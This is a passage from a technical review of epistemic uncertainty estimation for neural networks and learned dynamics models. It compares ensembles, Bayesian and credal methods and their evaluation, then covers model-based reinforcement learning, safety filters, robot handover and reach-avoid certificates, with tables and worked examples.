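In *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022) found the opposite for a single chain. An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. A molecular simulation uses the slope of this energy to get the forces on the atoms and move them step by step, so a learned potential serves as its dynamics model. The study began with a simple case, the energy of two atoms as a function of the distance between them. It trained on 100 noise-free points from a narrow range of distances and used ten chains of the No-U-Turn sampler as the reference.

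| Method | Error within the training range | Uncertainty outside it |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD, one chain | 0.011 | far too small |
| No-U-Turn sampler, ten chains | 0.014 | reference |
| SGLD, ten chains | 0.023 | close, but too large at medium distances |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.025 | close, but too small at short distances |

The single chain was the most accurate method within the training range, so a test on held-out data from that range would have ranked it first. But it was also the most overconfident where there were no data. Thaler and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the chain sampling only one mode of the posterior. They also ran tests on liquid water and a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, where the ensemble and the mini-batch sampler performed about equally well. The ensemble needed less training and tuning, and the sampler needed several chains to be reliable.

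The difference between the two papers could come from the shape of the posterior. One broad peak favours a single chain over an ensemble trained with weight decay, and several narrow peaks favour the ensemble. But Hoang and Ngo had no reference posterior, so their plot can't confirm this explanation.

Rankings of the methods can conflict even within one experiment. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, predicted the energies of 7,815 titanium dioxide structures with networks of about 2,700 weights. They compared ensembles of ten networks with three variational methods. Two used mean-field Gaussians and differed in how they reduced gradient noise (Flipout and local reparametrisation). The third sampled weights from a radial distribution by drawing a random direction in weight space and a separate random distance.

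The table gives averages over five runs from the September 2025 version of the paper. Calibration error compares stated and actual coverage at many levels, and lower is better. The fourth column is the share of the variation in absolute error explained by a straight-line fit to the stated uncertainty. Overlap is the share of the most uncertain quarter of predictions that are also in the quarter with the largest errors. Random selection would give 25%.

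| Training data and method | Mean absolute error | Calibration error | Error variation explained | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, ensemble | 0.005 | 0.05 | 51% | 45% |
| All, Flipout | 0.017 | 0.19 | 25% | 45% |
| All, local reparametrisation | 0.014 | 0.08 | 23% | 43% |
| All, radial | 0.019 | 0.19 | 33% | 44% |
| One fifth, ensemble | 0.023 | 0.10 | 59% | 59% |
| One fifth, Flipout | 0.031 | 0.17 | 33% | 52% |
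| One fifth, local reparametrisation | 0.033 | 0.17 | 35% | 51% |
| One fifth, radial | 0.046 | 0.06 | 30% | 46% |

With all the data, the ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated, and its uncertainty followed the errors most closely. With one fifth of the data, the radial network had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at identifying which predictions were wrong. Its lead in calibration is uncertain because both methods' scores varied by about 0.03 between runs. The ensemble's lead in overlap between uncertainty and error was much larger than the variation between runs. On the smaller dataset, the ensemble also had the lowest mean absolute error, but both mean-field networks had a lower root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight.

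The tuning may have put the variational methods at a disadvantage. Farris and colleagues first chose settings by the ELBO, but this gave unstable uncertainty estimates, so they switched to squared prediction error, which doesn't directly reward good uncertainty estimates. The study also tested energies, not the forces that move the atoms, so it doesn't show how uncertainty would grow over a simulation. The ensemble is clearly the best of these four methods for choosing which structures to calculate next, because overlap matters more than calibration for that task. An interval for the energy of a new structure depends on calibration, and the results on the small dataset slightly favor the radial network for that purpose, though this is uncertain.

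## Errors that disagreement between models cannot reveal

Every method described so far, from Markov chains to ensembles, measures how much predictions vary within one family of models. The members of that family share their inputs and usually their architecture and noise assumption. If one of these is wrong, all the members can make the same error, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays low because their predictions agree.

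### A variable missing from every model

Suppose the thrusters push less as the fuel tank empties. The tested command changes the velocity by 1.6 with a full tank but by only 0.8 with half a tank. The engineer fills the tank before every trial and doesn't give her model the fuel level. If her measurements keep averaging 1.6, the exact posterior narrows around a rule that is wrong for half a tank.

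| Trials at (1, 1) | Mean prediction | Epistemic standard deviation | Error at half a tank | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.371 | 0.535 | 0.571 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1.574 | 0.181 | 0.774 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.599 | 0.032 | 0.799 | 25 |

The posterior is correct for a model in which fuel doesn't matter. Ensembles, the bootstrap and SVGD fail in the same way, since no member can respond to the fuel level. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides the error of 0.8 on a single step, but the error adds up over a rollout. After ten steps the error is 8, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 3.2.

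Adding the missing input would restore the warning, even if the tank was full in every trial. Suppose the model includes a third term, w3·(1 − fuel)·(a1 + a2), where fuel is 1 for a full tank. This term is 0 throughout the log, so the posterior for w3 is the same as its standard normal prior. At half a tank, the epistemic variance for the tested command is 1.286 after three trials and still about 1 after a thousand. An ensemble with weight decay would not give this warning, because weight decay would shrink w3 to 0 in every member.

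A noise assumption that the models share can cause a similar error. The engineer's model treats the noise in each trial as independent. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from a wind that stays constant all day, and she runs all her trials on one day. If her model accounted for the wind, the epistemic variance for the tested command would be 0.5 after three trials and 0.4 after a thousand, but her posterior gives 0.286 and 0.001. Held-out trials from the same log wouldn't reveal either fault. She would need a trial on another day, or with less fuel.

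### Bias and the spread of predictions

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources:

- **approximation error:** even the best weights give wrong predictions, as with the missing fuel input
- **estimation bias:** training misses the best weights on average, because data are limited and methods such as weight decay restrict the fit
- **data uncertainty:** a different log would give a different fit
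- **procedural uncertainty:** a different random seed would give a different fit
- **distributional uncertainty:** conditions in use differ from those in the log

They argue that posteriors and ensembles capture only part of the data and procedural uncertainty, and neither kind of bias. A network that learns its own noise variance may even include bias in that variance, because it fits the variance to its average squared error. Suppose half the engineer's trials were run with a full tank and the rest with a half-full one. Without fuel level as an input, her model would predict 1.2 for the tested command, which would be 0.4 too high for one group and 0.4 too low for the other. This error would add 0.16 to the learned noise variance, bringing it to 1.16. Giving the model a fuel gauge reading would remove the added 0.16, but without one the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty includes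 it.

To test the argument, Jiménez and colleagues simulated a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is simple but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the oscillations on the left, where its noise estimate included its own errors and its epistemic uncertainty was low. As the dataset grew from 50 to 500 points, the ensemble became more confident on the left, but its predictions there remained poor.

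As a reference, the group generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. The variance across all 200 networks includes both data and procedural uncertainty. The table compares this variance with each method's epistemic variance, averaged over the test inputs. The published biases are in the units of the outcome, so they are squared here for comparison with the variances.

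| Method | Variance, 100 points | Squared bias, 100 points | Variance, 500 points | Squared bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrap | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |
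| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |

With 100 points, deep ensembles, the bootstrap and dropout all estimated variances well below the reference, and their squared bias was larger than those estimates. In the paper's table, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were far above the reference at both dataset sizes, which contradicts the paper's claim that every method it evaluated falls below it. The paper attributes high Bayesian estimates on small datasets to a failure to learn the data. This is plausible for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose noise estimate with 100 points was about eleven times the reference's.

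An uncertainty estimate that exceeds the reference isn't always wrong, though. Like the bootstrap, the reference measures how much fits would vary over new logs. For the untested command, that variation can be 0 even when the exact posterior variance is 2.

An exact posterior includes the estimation bias that its prior causes, provided that the prior and the model are right, so the claim that posteriors leave out bias is also too broad. With the engineer's standard normal prior, the fitted prediction for the tested command has a variance of 0.245 between logs. The pull of the prior adds a squared bias of 0.041, averaged over vehicles whose weights follow the prior. The sum is the exact posterior variance, 0.286. For the untested command, the whole posterior variance of 2 is squared bias from the prior. The posterior doesn't include approximation error, such as the effect of leaving out the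 fuel level.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The separate check is sound, but estimates from approximate methods are not always lower bounds. Mean-field inference gave the tested command a variance of 0.5, while the exact variance is 0.286.

### Disagreement lost through averaging

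Disagreement can also shrink without the members learning anything. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers ensembles in which each member is the average of several networks. In the thruster example, networks trained without weight decay from standard normal starting weights have a variance of 2 for the untested command. If each member is the average of M such networks, the variance between members falls to 2/M, or 0.02 for M = 100, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before.

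Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which he combined into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them about photographs of house numbers fell sharply, and that disagreement became slightly worse at separating those photographs from images like the training data. Part of the fall comes from the design, because the largest groups left only two averages to compare, and the variance of two values around their own mean is on average half the true variance.

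His more important suggestion is that a wide network may do this averaging internally. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, so a wide network might behave like an ensemble of smaller ones. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would disagree too little. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied their width. Their disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell as the networks got wider, on both digits and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed. Yet ranking images by disagreement detected unfamiliar clothing images slightly better in the wider ensembles. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection got worse in similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

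Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement. He searched one wide digit classifier for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the digits well but overlapped as little as possible. The smaller networks formed by these subsets disagreed almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. But the search rewarded differences between the subsets, so it may have created some of this disagreement.

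For larger image models, he skipped the step that averages information from different parts of the picture and treated each part's prediction as an ensemble member. Setting aside the images with the most disagreement improved accuracy on the rest, but calibration was worse for the residual networks he tested. Different parts of a picture show different things, so disagreement between their predictions does not necessarily reflect uncertainty about the weights.

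Kirsch says his results are consistent with internal averaging but don't prove it. The evidence is weak for large models because the experiment that varied width used only small networks. He also points to theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, but this requires their starting outputs to be negligible. With ordinary random starts, the members still disagree under the wide-network formula that Zanger and colleagues restated in 2026, with a variance of 0.66 in the earlier one-record example. Whether width removes disagreement therefore depends on how the networks start.

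### One distribution or a set of distributions

Some researchers think the problem lies in using a single probability distribution to represent ignorance. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a Bayesian has to assign definite probabilities even without any relevant knowledge. Its proposed alternatives include credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. If the engineer knows nothing about the chance of touching the dock, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.5, but a credal set can give the whole range from 0 to 1.

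One of their objections is that a prior meant to express ignorance depends on how one describes the problem. Suppose the engineer knows only that the vehicle covers one metre at a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second. If all speeds are equally likely, the probability that the vehicle's speed exceeds 1.5 metres per second is 1/2. If all travel times are equally likely, the probability is 1/3. A credal set containing both distributions gives a range of probabilities from 1/3 to 1/2.

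Bayesians reply that one can put a prior on the uncertain part of the prior. For the thrusters, prior variances of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave epistemic variances of 0.2, 2 and 20 for the untested command. If the engineer gives each prior variance a probability of 1/3, the three trials change these probabilities to about 17%, 53% and 29%, and the overall epistemic variance is 7.0. Manchingal and colleagues concede that such hierarchical models could address some of their objections, but say that the models require too much computation in high-dimensional problems.

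The richer prior gives a usable number, but that number depends on the three initial probabilities, which the engineer made up. A set of posteriors shows how much the result depends on the prior, since it gives a range of 0.2 to 20 for the untested command but only 0.125 to 0.328 for the tested one. Someone still has to choose which priors belong in the set. Neither approach helps with the missing fuel input if every distribution considered leaves out fuel.

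Comparisons of the two approaches often use differently trained networks, so it is hard to tell whether the approach or the training caused a difference in results. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building both representations from the same predictions. The distribution gives every member's prediction equal weight. The credal set is bounded by the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. If two members give the vehicle a 10% and a 90% chance of touching the dock, the set covers every probability from 10% to 90%.

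They then reduced each representation to a single number, using three measures for each. For distributions, they used mutual information, the variance of the class probabilities and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from a central one. For credal sets, they used the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, the generalised Hartley measure and the maximum mean imprecision. With two classes, the last two both equal the width of the interval, which is 0.8 in the dock example.

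The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six kinds of Bayesian network and ensemble. The rejection score is the average accuracy as a program sets aside a growing share of the most uncertain images. Random guessing would score 0.5 on detection, and perfect separation would score 1.

| Measure | Representation | Rejection | Detection, house numbers | Detection, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
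| Mutual information | distribution | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Variance | distribution | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Entropy difference | credal set | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Generalised Hartley | credal set | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | credal set | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

For detecting house numbers, the best credal measure beat the best distribution measure by 0.013, but the gap between the best and worst measures within each representation was about 0.05. The choice of measure therefore mattered more than the choice between a distribution and a set. Entropy difference is popular, but it gives a probability interval from 0.5 to 1 a score of 1 bit, the same as the interval from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance. The generalised Hartley measure did better, but it has to consider every subset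 of the classes, which means 1,024 subsets for ten classes and about 10 to the power 30 for a hundred.

### Training members for different conditions

A credal set built from an ordinary ensemble still reflects only the disagreement that random seeds produce. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduced CreDRO, which trains each member for a different degree of change between the training data and the data met in later use. With five members and batches of 128 records, the first member learns only from the 64 records with the highest loss in each batch. The next three learn from the 80, 96 and 112 records with the highest loss, and the fifth learns from all 128. CreDRO then forms a credal set from the lowest and highest probabilities that the members give each class, and reports the entropy difference.

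With 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CreDRO scored 0.927 at detecting photographs of places, compared with 0.900 for a deep ensemble that used mutual information. An ordinary ensemble converted into credal sets scored 0.916, so more than half of the gain came from changing the representation and the uncertainty measure. CreDRO also gave the best results when a program set aside uncertain tissue images from hospitals and scanners that were absent from training.

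The reason for the remaining gain is less certain. In tests with five members, the group varied the smallest share of records that any member used from 50% to 90%. The detection scores barely changed, apart from a drop of 0.005 on house numbers. The group interprets this as robustness, but it also suggests that preparing members for very different conditions contributes little. In any case, CreDRO only changes which recorded examples count. The engineer's log contains no trial at half a tank, so no selection from it can show what happens there.

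### Why evaluation scores rank methods differently

Researchers usually test epistemic estimates by checking whether they are higher for unfamiliar inputs, or by setting aside the most uncertain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. An estimate can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a model predicts whether the vehicle will touch the dock. It is wrong on half of 100 familiar but windy approaches, and on 10% of 100 calm approaches to an unfamiliar dock. A good epistemic estimate is higher for the unfamiliar dock, so it does well at detection, but setting aside the approaches to that dock leaves an accuracy of 50%. An estimate that is higher for the windy approaches, because it wrongly counts the effect of wind as a lack of knowledge, leaves an accuracy of 90%.

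Jiménez and colleagues point out that rejection tests favor estimates of total uncertainty, while detection results depend on which unfamiliar data the researchers choose. Neither test shows which sources of epistemic uncertainty an estimate includes. In the 2026 comparison of representations, entropy difference ranked last at rejection on CIFAR-10 but second at detecting clothing.

A more direct approach would be a loss that is lowest when a model reports its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, as the Gaussian loss is lowest when it predicts the noise correctly. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that there seems to be no such loss. With the dock models, for example, a score based on the average prediction and one outcome is the same whether two members predict 0.9 and 0.1 or both predict 0.5, because the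 average is 0.5 in both cases.

Scoring joint predictions can separate them, as it could for two trials of the untested command. Such a score favours models that account for repeated errors, which is important in a rollout. But it can't reveal a missing variable unless that variable changes in the test trials.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes another test, epistemic calibration, for predictions with two possible outcomes. It groups inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the members. In each group, the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the observed frequency should equal the members' variance. For members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If the vehicle touches the dock in half of these cases, the average squared distance is also 0.16, so the members pass. If it touches in 70% of cases, the average squared distance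 is 0.20, so the error is 0.04.

This test is stricter than ordinary calibration because it doesn't pool cases that have the same average prediction but different disagreement. However, it doesn't check whether the disagreement is the right size. The average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared error of the average prediction, so the variance cancels:

error = (observed frequency − average prediction)²

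Within each group, the test measures only whether the average prediction is right, so two identical networks that both predict 0.5 would also pass if half the approaches ended in contact, even though their epistemic variance is 0. Grouping is also difficult in practice. With five members, dividing each member's prediction into ten ranges gives 100,000 possible groups, so Hoarau suggests clustering similar predictions instead.

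His experiments show how much a method's score depends on whether its model fits the problem. By this test, Bayesian logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data that suited such a boundary. On CIFAR-10, where the classes don't separate so simply, it scored worse than every other method based on posteriors or ensembles except random forests.

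## Acting on uncertainty about the dynamics

A planner compares many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Some sequences score well because they are good, and others because errors in the model inflate their predicted reward. Picking the highest score therefore favours overestimates, a problem called model exploitation. If the planner can identify which predictions rest on little data, it can discount them.

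Suppose the engineer wants the largest velocity change, and her planner uses a single model trained without weight decay from standard normal starting weights. Every such model predicts 1.6 for the tested command, but its prediction for the thrusters in opposition depends only on the starting weights. In 26% of training runs, the model predicts more than 1.6 for either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the planner chooses that command. The predicted change in those runs averages 2.3, while the real change averages 0 over vehicles that follow the prior.

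The overestimate grows with the number of sequences. If ten sequences are equally good and the model's errors for them are independent with a variance of 1, the model overestimates the one that looks best by 1.5 on average. With 1,000 sequences, the average overestimate is 3.2.

### A bound on the shortfall

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. Let η(π) be the expected return of policy π on the real system and η̂(π) its expected return in the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues express model exploitation as

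η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C

C ∝ Σₜ γᵗ · Σₖ₌₀ᵗ max D(p, p̂)

D is the total variation distance between the real distribution of the next state, p, and the predicted one, p̂. The maximum is over all states and actions in the region where the program uses the model. The inner sum accounts for errors at earlier steps, any of which can affect the reward at step t.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 0.1 at every step, which makes D about 0.04. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, C equals the double sum. Over ten steps it is 0.04 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2.2, and the highest possible return is 10. Over 50 steps it is 51, more than the highest possible return of 50, so the bound is uninformative.

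Short rollouts keep C small, but they can make a plan short-sighted. The alternative is to use the model only where D is small. Nobody can measure D directly, because p is unknown, so programs use epistemic uncertainty instead. Frauenknecht's group make this substitution on the condition that the model has enough capacity to represent the system. A model without the fuel level as an input doesn't meet that condition.

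### Exploration

An exploration program sends the machine to states where the model's uncertainty is high, so it mainly needs to rank states correctly by uncertainty. If an estimate is too high, the program wastes a trial, but the new data correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct, because the program may never visit that state. Using the exact posterior, the engineer would choose the untested command, which has a variance of 2, over the tested one, which has a variance of 0.286. Mean-field inference would give her no reason to prefer the untested command.

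*Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) uses one ensemble both to explore and to act cautiously. During exploration, the planner raises an action's score in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement about its outcome. Disagreement is measured by the Jensen–Rényi divergence, a variant of mutual information based on a form of entropy that has a closed formula here.

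Suppose two members predict −1 and 1 for one command, each with a noise variance of 1. For another command, both predict 0 with a noise variance of 100. The total variances are 2 and 100, so a planner that maximized total variance would choose the second command and learn nothing about the mean. The divergences are 0.38 and 0, so Kim's planner would choose the first. Once the robot is in use, Kim's planner instead penalizes total variance, because noise can also cause an accident.

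Kim and colleagues suggest ending exploration when disagreement is so low that the robot is mostly pursuing its task. This works only if disagreement falls because of relevant data. With mean-field inference, repeating the tested command also lowers the variance for the untested one, so the engineer could stop exploring without ever trying that command.

### Learning from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from an existing log, with no new trials to expose an overestimate. *MOPO* (2020) therefore trains the policy in the model with a penalised reward:

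r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalties along a policy's trajectories add up to at least C, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. *MOPO* proves that the trained policy can compete with any policy that stays where u is small enough, provided that u is an upper bound on the model's error, up to a constant factor.

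In practice, u has no such guarantee. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments used only the largest noise estimate of any ensemble member. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), say that MOPO typically uses ensemble disagreement. Both kinds of score ranked errors well in tests by Lu and colleagues, but ranking errors well does not guarantee the upper bound that the proof needs.

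Suppose a rollout uses the ensemble member with weights (3, −1.4), which predicts 4.4 for the untested command and 1.6 for the tested one. If the starting variance was 1 and training used no weight decay, the ensemble's standard deviation is 1.41 for the untested command and 0 for the tested one. The penalty then makes the tested command look better once λ exceeds 1.98. If the stated standard deviations were ten times too small, λ would have to exceed 19.8, so tuning λ can correct a constant error in scale. Tuning can't help if both commands get the same uncertainty, as they do with mean-field inference. It also can't correct the growing shortfall that Singh found in the quadruped model. That model's penalty follows the approach that *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted from MOPO for robots.

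*MOReL* (2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and a rollout that enters an unknown pair receives a reward of −κ and moves to a state where it stops. A pair counts as unknown if the members' predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Under MOPO, a high enough predicted reward can still outweigh the penalty. MOReL prevents this for pairs above the threshold, but it applies no penalty below it, so a pair with misleadingly low disagreement counts as known.

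Caution can also reduce reward. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) trained an ensemble to balance a pole on a cart, after removing all records in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. Their planner subtracted a multiple of the predicted variance from the return and used the same ensemble member throughout each rollout. Over three runs, it spent less time in the removed region but earned less reward. Avoiding that region made this task no safer, because leaning that way was no more dangerous than leaning the other way, but the planner couldn't have learned this from its data.

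### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a failure. If the filter uses a learned model, it also has to reject actions whose outcomes the model can't predict reliably, so it needs a threshold that separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) bases the threshold on K, the share of predicted variance that comes from the system's noise. Infoprop also uses K. The paper's filter, UPSi, allows an action only if K, averaged over the state variables, is at least ξ throughout the predicted path. The table applies this rule with ξ = 0.6 to one step of the thruster model, using variances from earlier sections and a noise variance of 1.

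| Method | K, tested command | K, untested command | Untested command allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.78 | 0.33 | no |
| Ensemble, starting variance 1 | 1 | 0.33 | no |
| Ensemble, starting variance 1, with weight decay | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Mean-field | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| Dropout, k = 0.5, no weight decay | 0.64 | 0.64 | yes |
| Whole posterior cooled to T = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.83 | yes |

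Raising ξ to 0.7 would make the mean-field filter reject the untested command, but also the tested one. The ratio K can also be close to 1 when the error is large, if the noise is much larger. For example, K is 0.98 when the epistemic variance is 2 and the noise variance is 100.

For actions that pass the threshold, UPSi computes a region around the predicted path that should contain every state the system could reach. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that it does if the real noise is bounded, the model's estimate of it isn't too low, the members' errors average out and the dynamics are smooth. The region grows with the noise and with the error from treating the dynamics as locally linear, but not with disagreement, so a consistent bias below the threshold could carry the vehicle outside the region. In the group's benchmark tests, a simplified version of UPSi had far fewer failures than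 earlier neural-network filters, but the proof doesn't cover the simplifications.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives up the formal guarantee so that its filter can handle larger systems. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning. In each state, the filter sets a linear constraint on commands and replaces any command that violates it with the nearest allowed one. For example, if a1 and a2 must each lie between −1 and 1 and the constraint is a1 + a2 ≥ 1, the filter changes (1, −1) to (1, 0).

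The filter trains entirely inside the model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain enough, and a large penalty when a rollout becomes unsafe or too uncertain. It therefore learns to act early, for instance before a vehicle is moving too fast to stop in front of a wall. A separate term discourages it from restricting the control policy more than necessary. The policy then collects new data through the filter, the model becomes certain about more states, and the next filter can allow more.

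Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart that must reach a goal while balancing a pole, and on a walking robot with 17 state variables. Over ten seeds, they counted every failure (constraint violation) during training after each method had received the same amount of initial data. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three alternatives. These were PPO-Lagrangian, which limits failures on average; a method that learned a filter by trial and error on the simulator; and Infoprop with no safety mechanism. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run.

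Infoprop without a filter earned more reward on both tasks but failed far more often. Uncertainty-aware rollouts alone were not enough for safe exploration, because a model's uncertainty can be low for an action that leads to a fall. The ablations in the main text changed the filter's design and training but kept the uncertainty limit, so they don't show how many failures that limit prevented. All the tests were in simulation.

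### Eleven minutes on a real robot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop on a physical robot, the Mini Wheelbot. This small unicycle robot has to balance while it drives, and it can steer only indirectly, through the motion of its wheels. Its contact with the ground is also hard to simulate. The first data came from one minute of laps driven by joystick, while an existing predictive controller kept the robot upright. After that, the policy drove the robot, and a computing cluster retrained the dynamics model and the policy on the new data.

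The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real-world experience and reached its best performance after 11 minutes. It then averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller. Its top speed was 0.97 metres per second, compared with 0.33. It had learned to slip in a controlled way through fast corners.

The threefold gain in speed comes from a single training run and is relative to a joystick-driven controller that wasn't designed for racing. The result shows that a policy can learn a difficult task on hardware from a learned model. Subhasish and colleagues didn't repeat the run without Infoprop's uncertainty handling, so we can't tell whether the uncertainty estimate was necessary.

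Other changes can also limit the damage from model errors. In 2023 Ruijie Zheng and others reported that an agent with a single dynamics model could do at least as well as one with an ensemble if training kept its value function smooth. A value function estimates the future return from each state. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, a prediction that is off by ε changes the estimated value by at most L·ε. For an error of 0.1, this limit is 2 when L is 20 but only 0.2 when L is 2. Smoothing can therefore replace an ensemble used only to help train a good policy. It can't replace one that a filter or an exploration program relies on, because it doesn't show whether an individual prediction is likely to be wrong.

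### Handing over to a person

A robot that can ask for help has to decide when help is worth the interruption. If a collision is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 2%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose the predicted position is three stated standard deviations from a wall. With Gaussian errors, the stated probability of a collision is about 0.1%, so the robot carries on. But if the stated standard deviation is 6.6 times too small, as it was for the quadruped model's one-step predictions, the real probability is 32%.

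Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, studied an easier version of this decision. A vision-language-action policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It predicts actions, not next states, but it too can meet inputs unlike its training data. The usual estimate compares the outputs of at least two separately trained policies. Keller's group instead add an uncertainty estimate to one finished policy. They take the internal features z that the policy computes for an input, and the features Z of its training examples, and calculate

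u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) · (K + λI)⁻¹ · k(Z, z)

This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, where k is a Gaussian kernel, K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and λ is here a small constant. With a single training example and λ = 0.001, u is 0.001 at that example and 0.75 where the kernel value is 0.5. Like random network distillation, the formula uses no outcomes, so it measures how unfamiliar an input is rather than whether the policy will fail.

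The tests used SmolVLA, a small policy of this kind, on ten simulated household tasks. A program handed the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a person. In the table, 0 is the result of choosing situations at random, and 1 is the result of choosing them with hindsight. The last column comes from a separate experiment with altered camera images, instructions or robot readings.

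| Basis for handing over | Policies needed | All tasks together | Within each task | Within each task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the action network | 1 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Features from the vision-language network | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | – | 0.52 | – | – |

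The single-policy estimates did about as well as disagreement and were up to about 50 times faster to compute. But counting the demonstrations for each task worked just as well for comparisons across tasks, so that test mostly measured how well a score distinguished tasks with little training data. Within a task, all the scores performed poorly until Keller's group altered the inputs. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so handing control to it was more useful than it might be after an unexpected fault.

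The scores also don't give the probability of failure. Some alterations that the estimate detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Keller and colleagues report that their better estimate would let the robot handle 30% of situations itself while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the stronger policy's, but they found that share after seeing the outcomes. An operator would have to set the cut-off beforehand, which requires calibrating the scores against real failures.

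### Certificates that depend on the inference method

Some programs go further and calculate a guaranteed minimum probability that a policy will succeed. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) did this in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* for a simulated point mass that must reach a goal without touching an obstacle. They divided the possible positions and velocities into small cells and worked backwards from the goal. At the last step, cells in the goal get the value 1 and all others get 0. At each earlier step, a cell's value is a lower bound on the chance that the mass, starting from the worst point in the cell, moves to cells from which the policy succeeds.

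They learned the dynamics with both variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They trained the learned policy in the model with ordinary reward-based training, and chose the synthesised policy to maximise the certificate. The table gives the average certified lower bound over all cells and the share of simulated runs that reached the goal safely.

| Policy and inference method | Average certified bound | Successful runs |
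|---|---|---|
| Learned, variational | 0.399 | 83% |
| Learned, HMC | 0.212 | 79% |
| Synthesised, variational | 0.762 | 100% |
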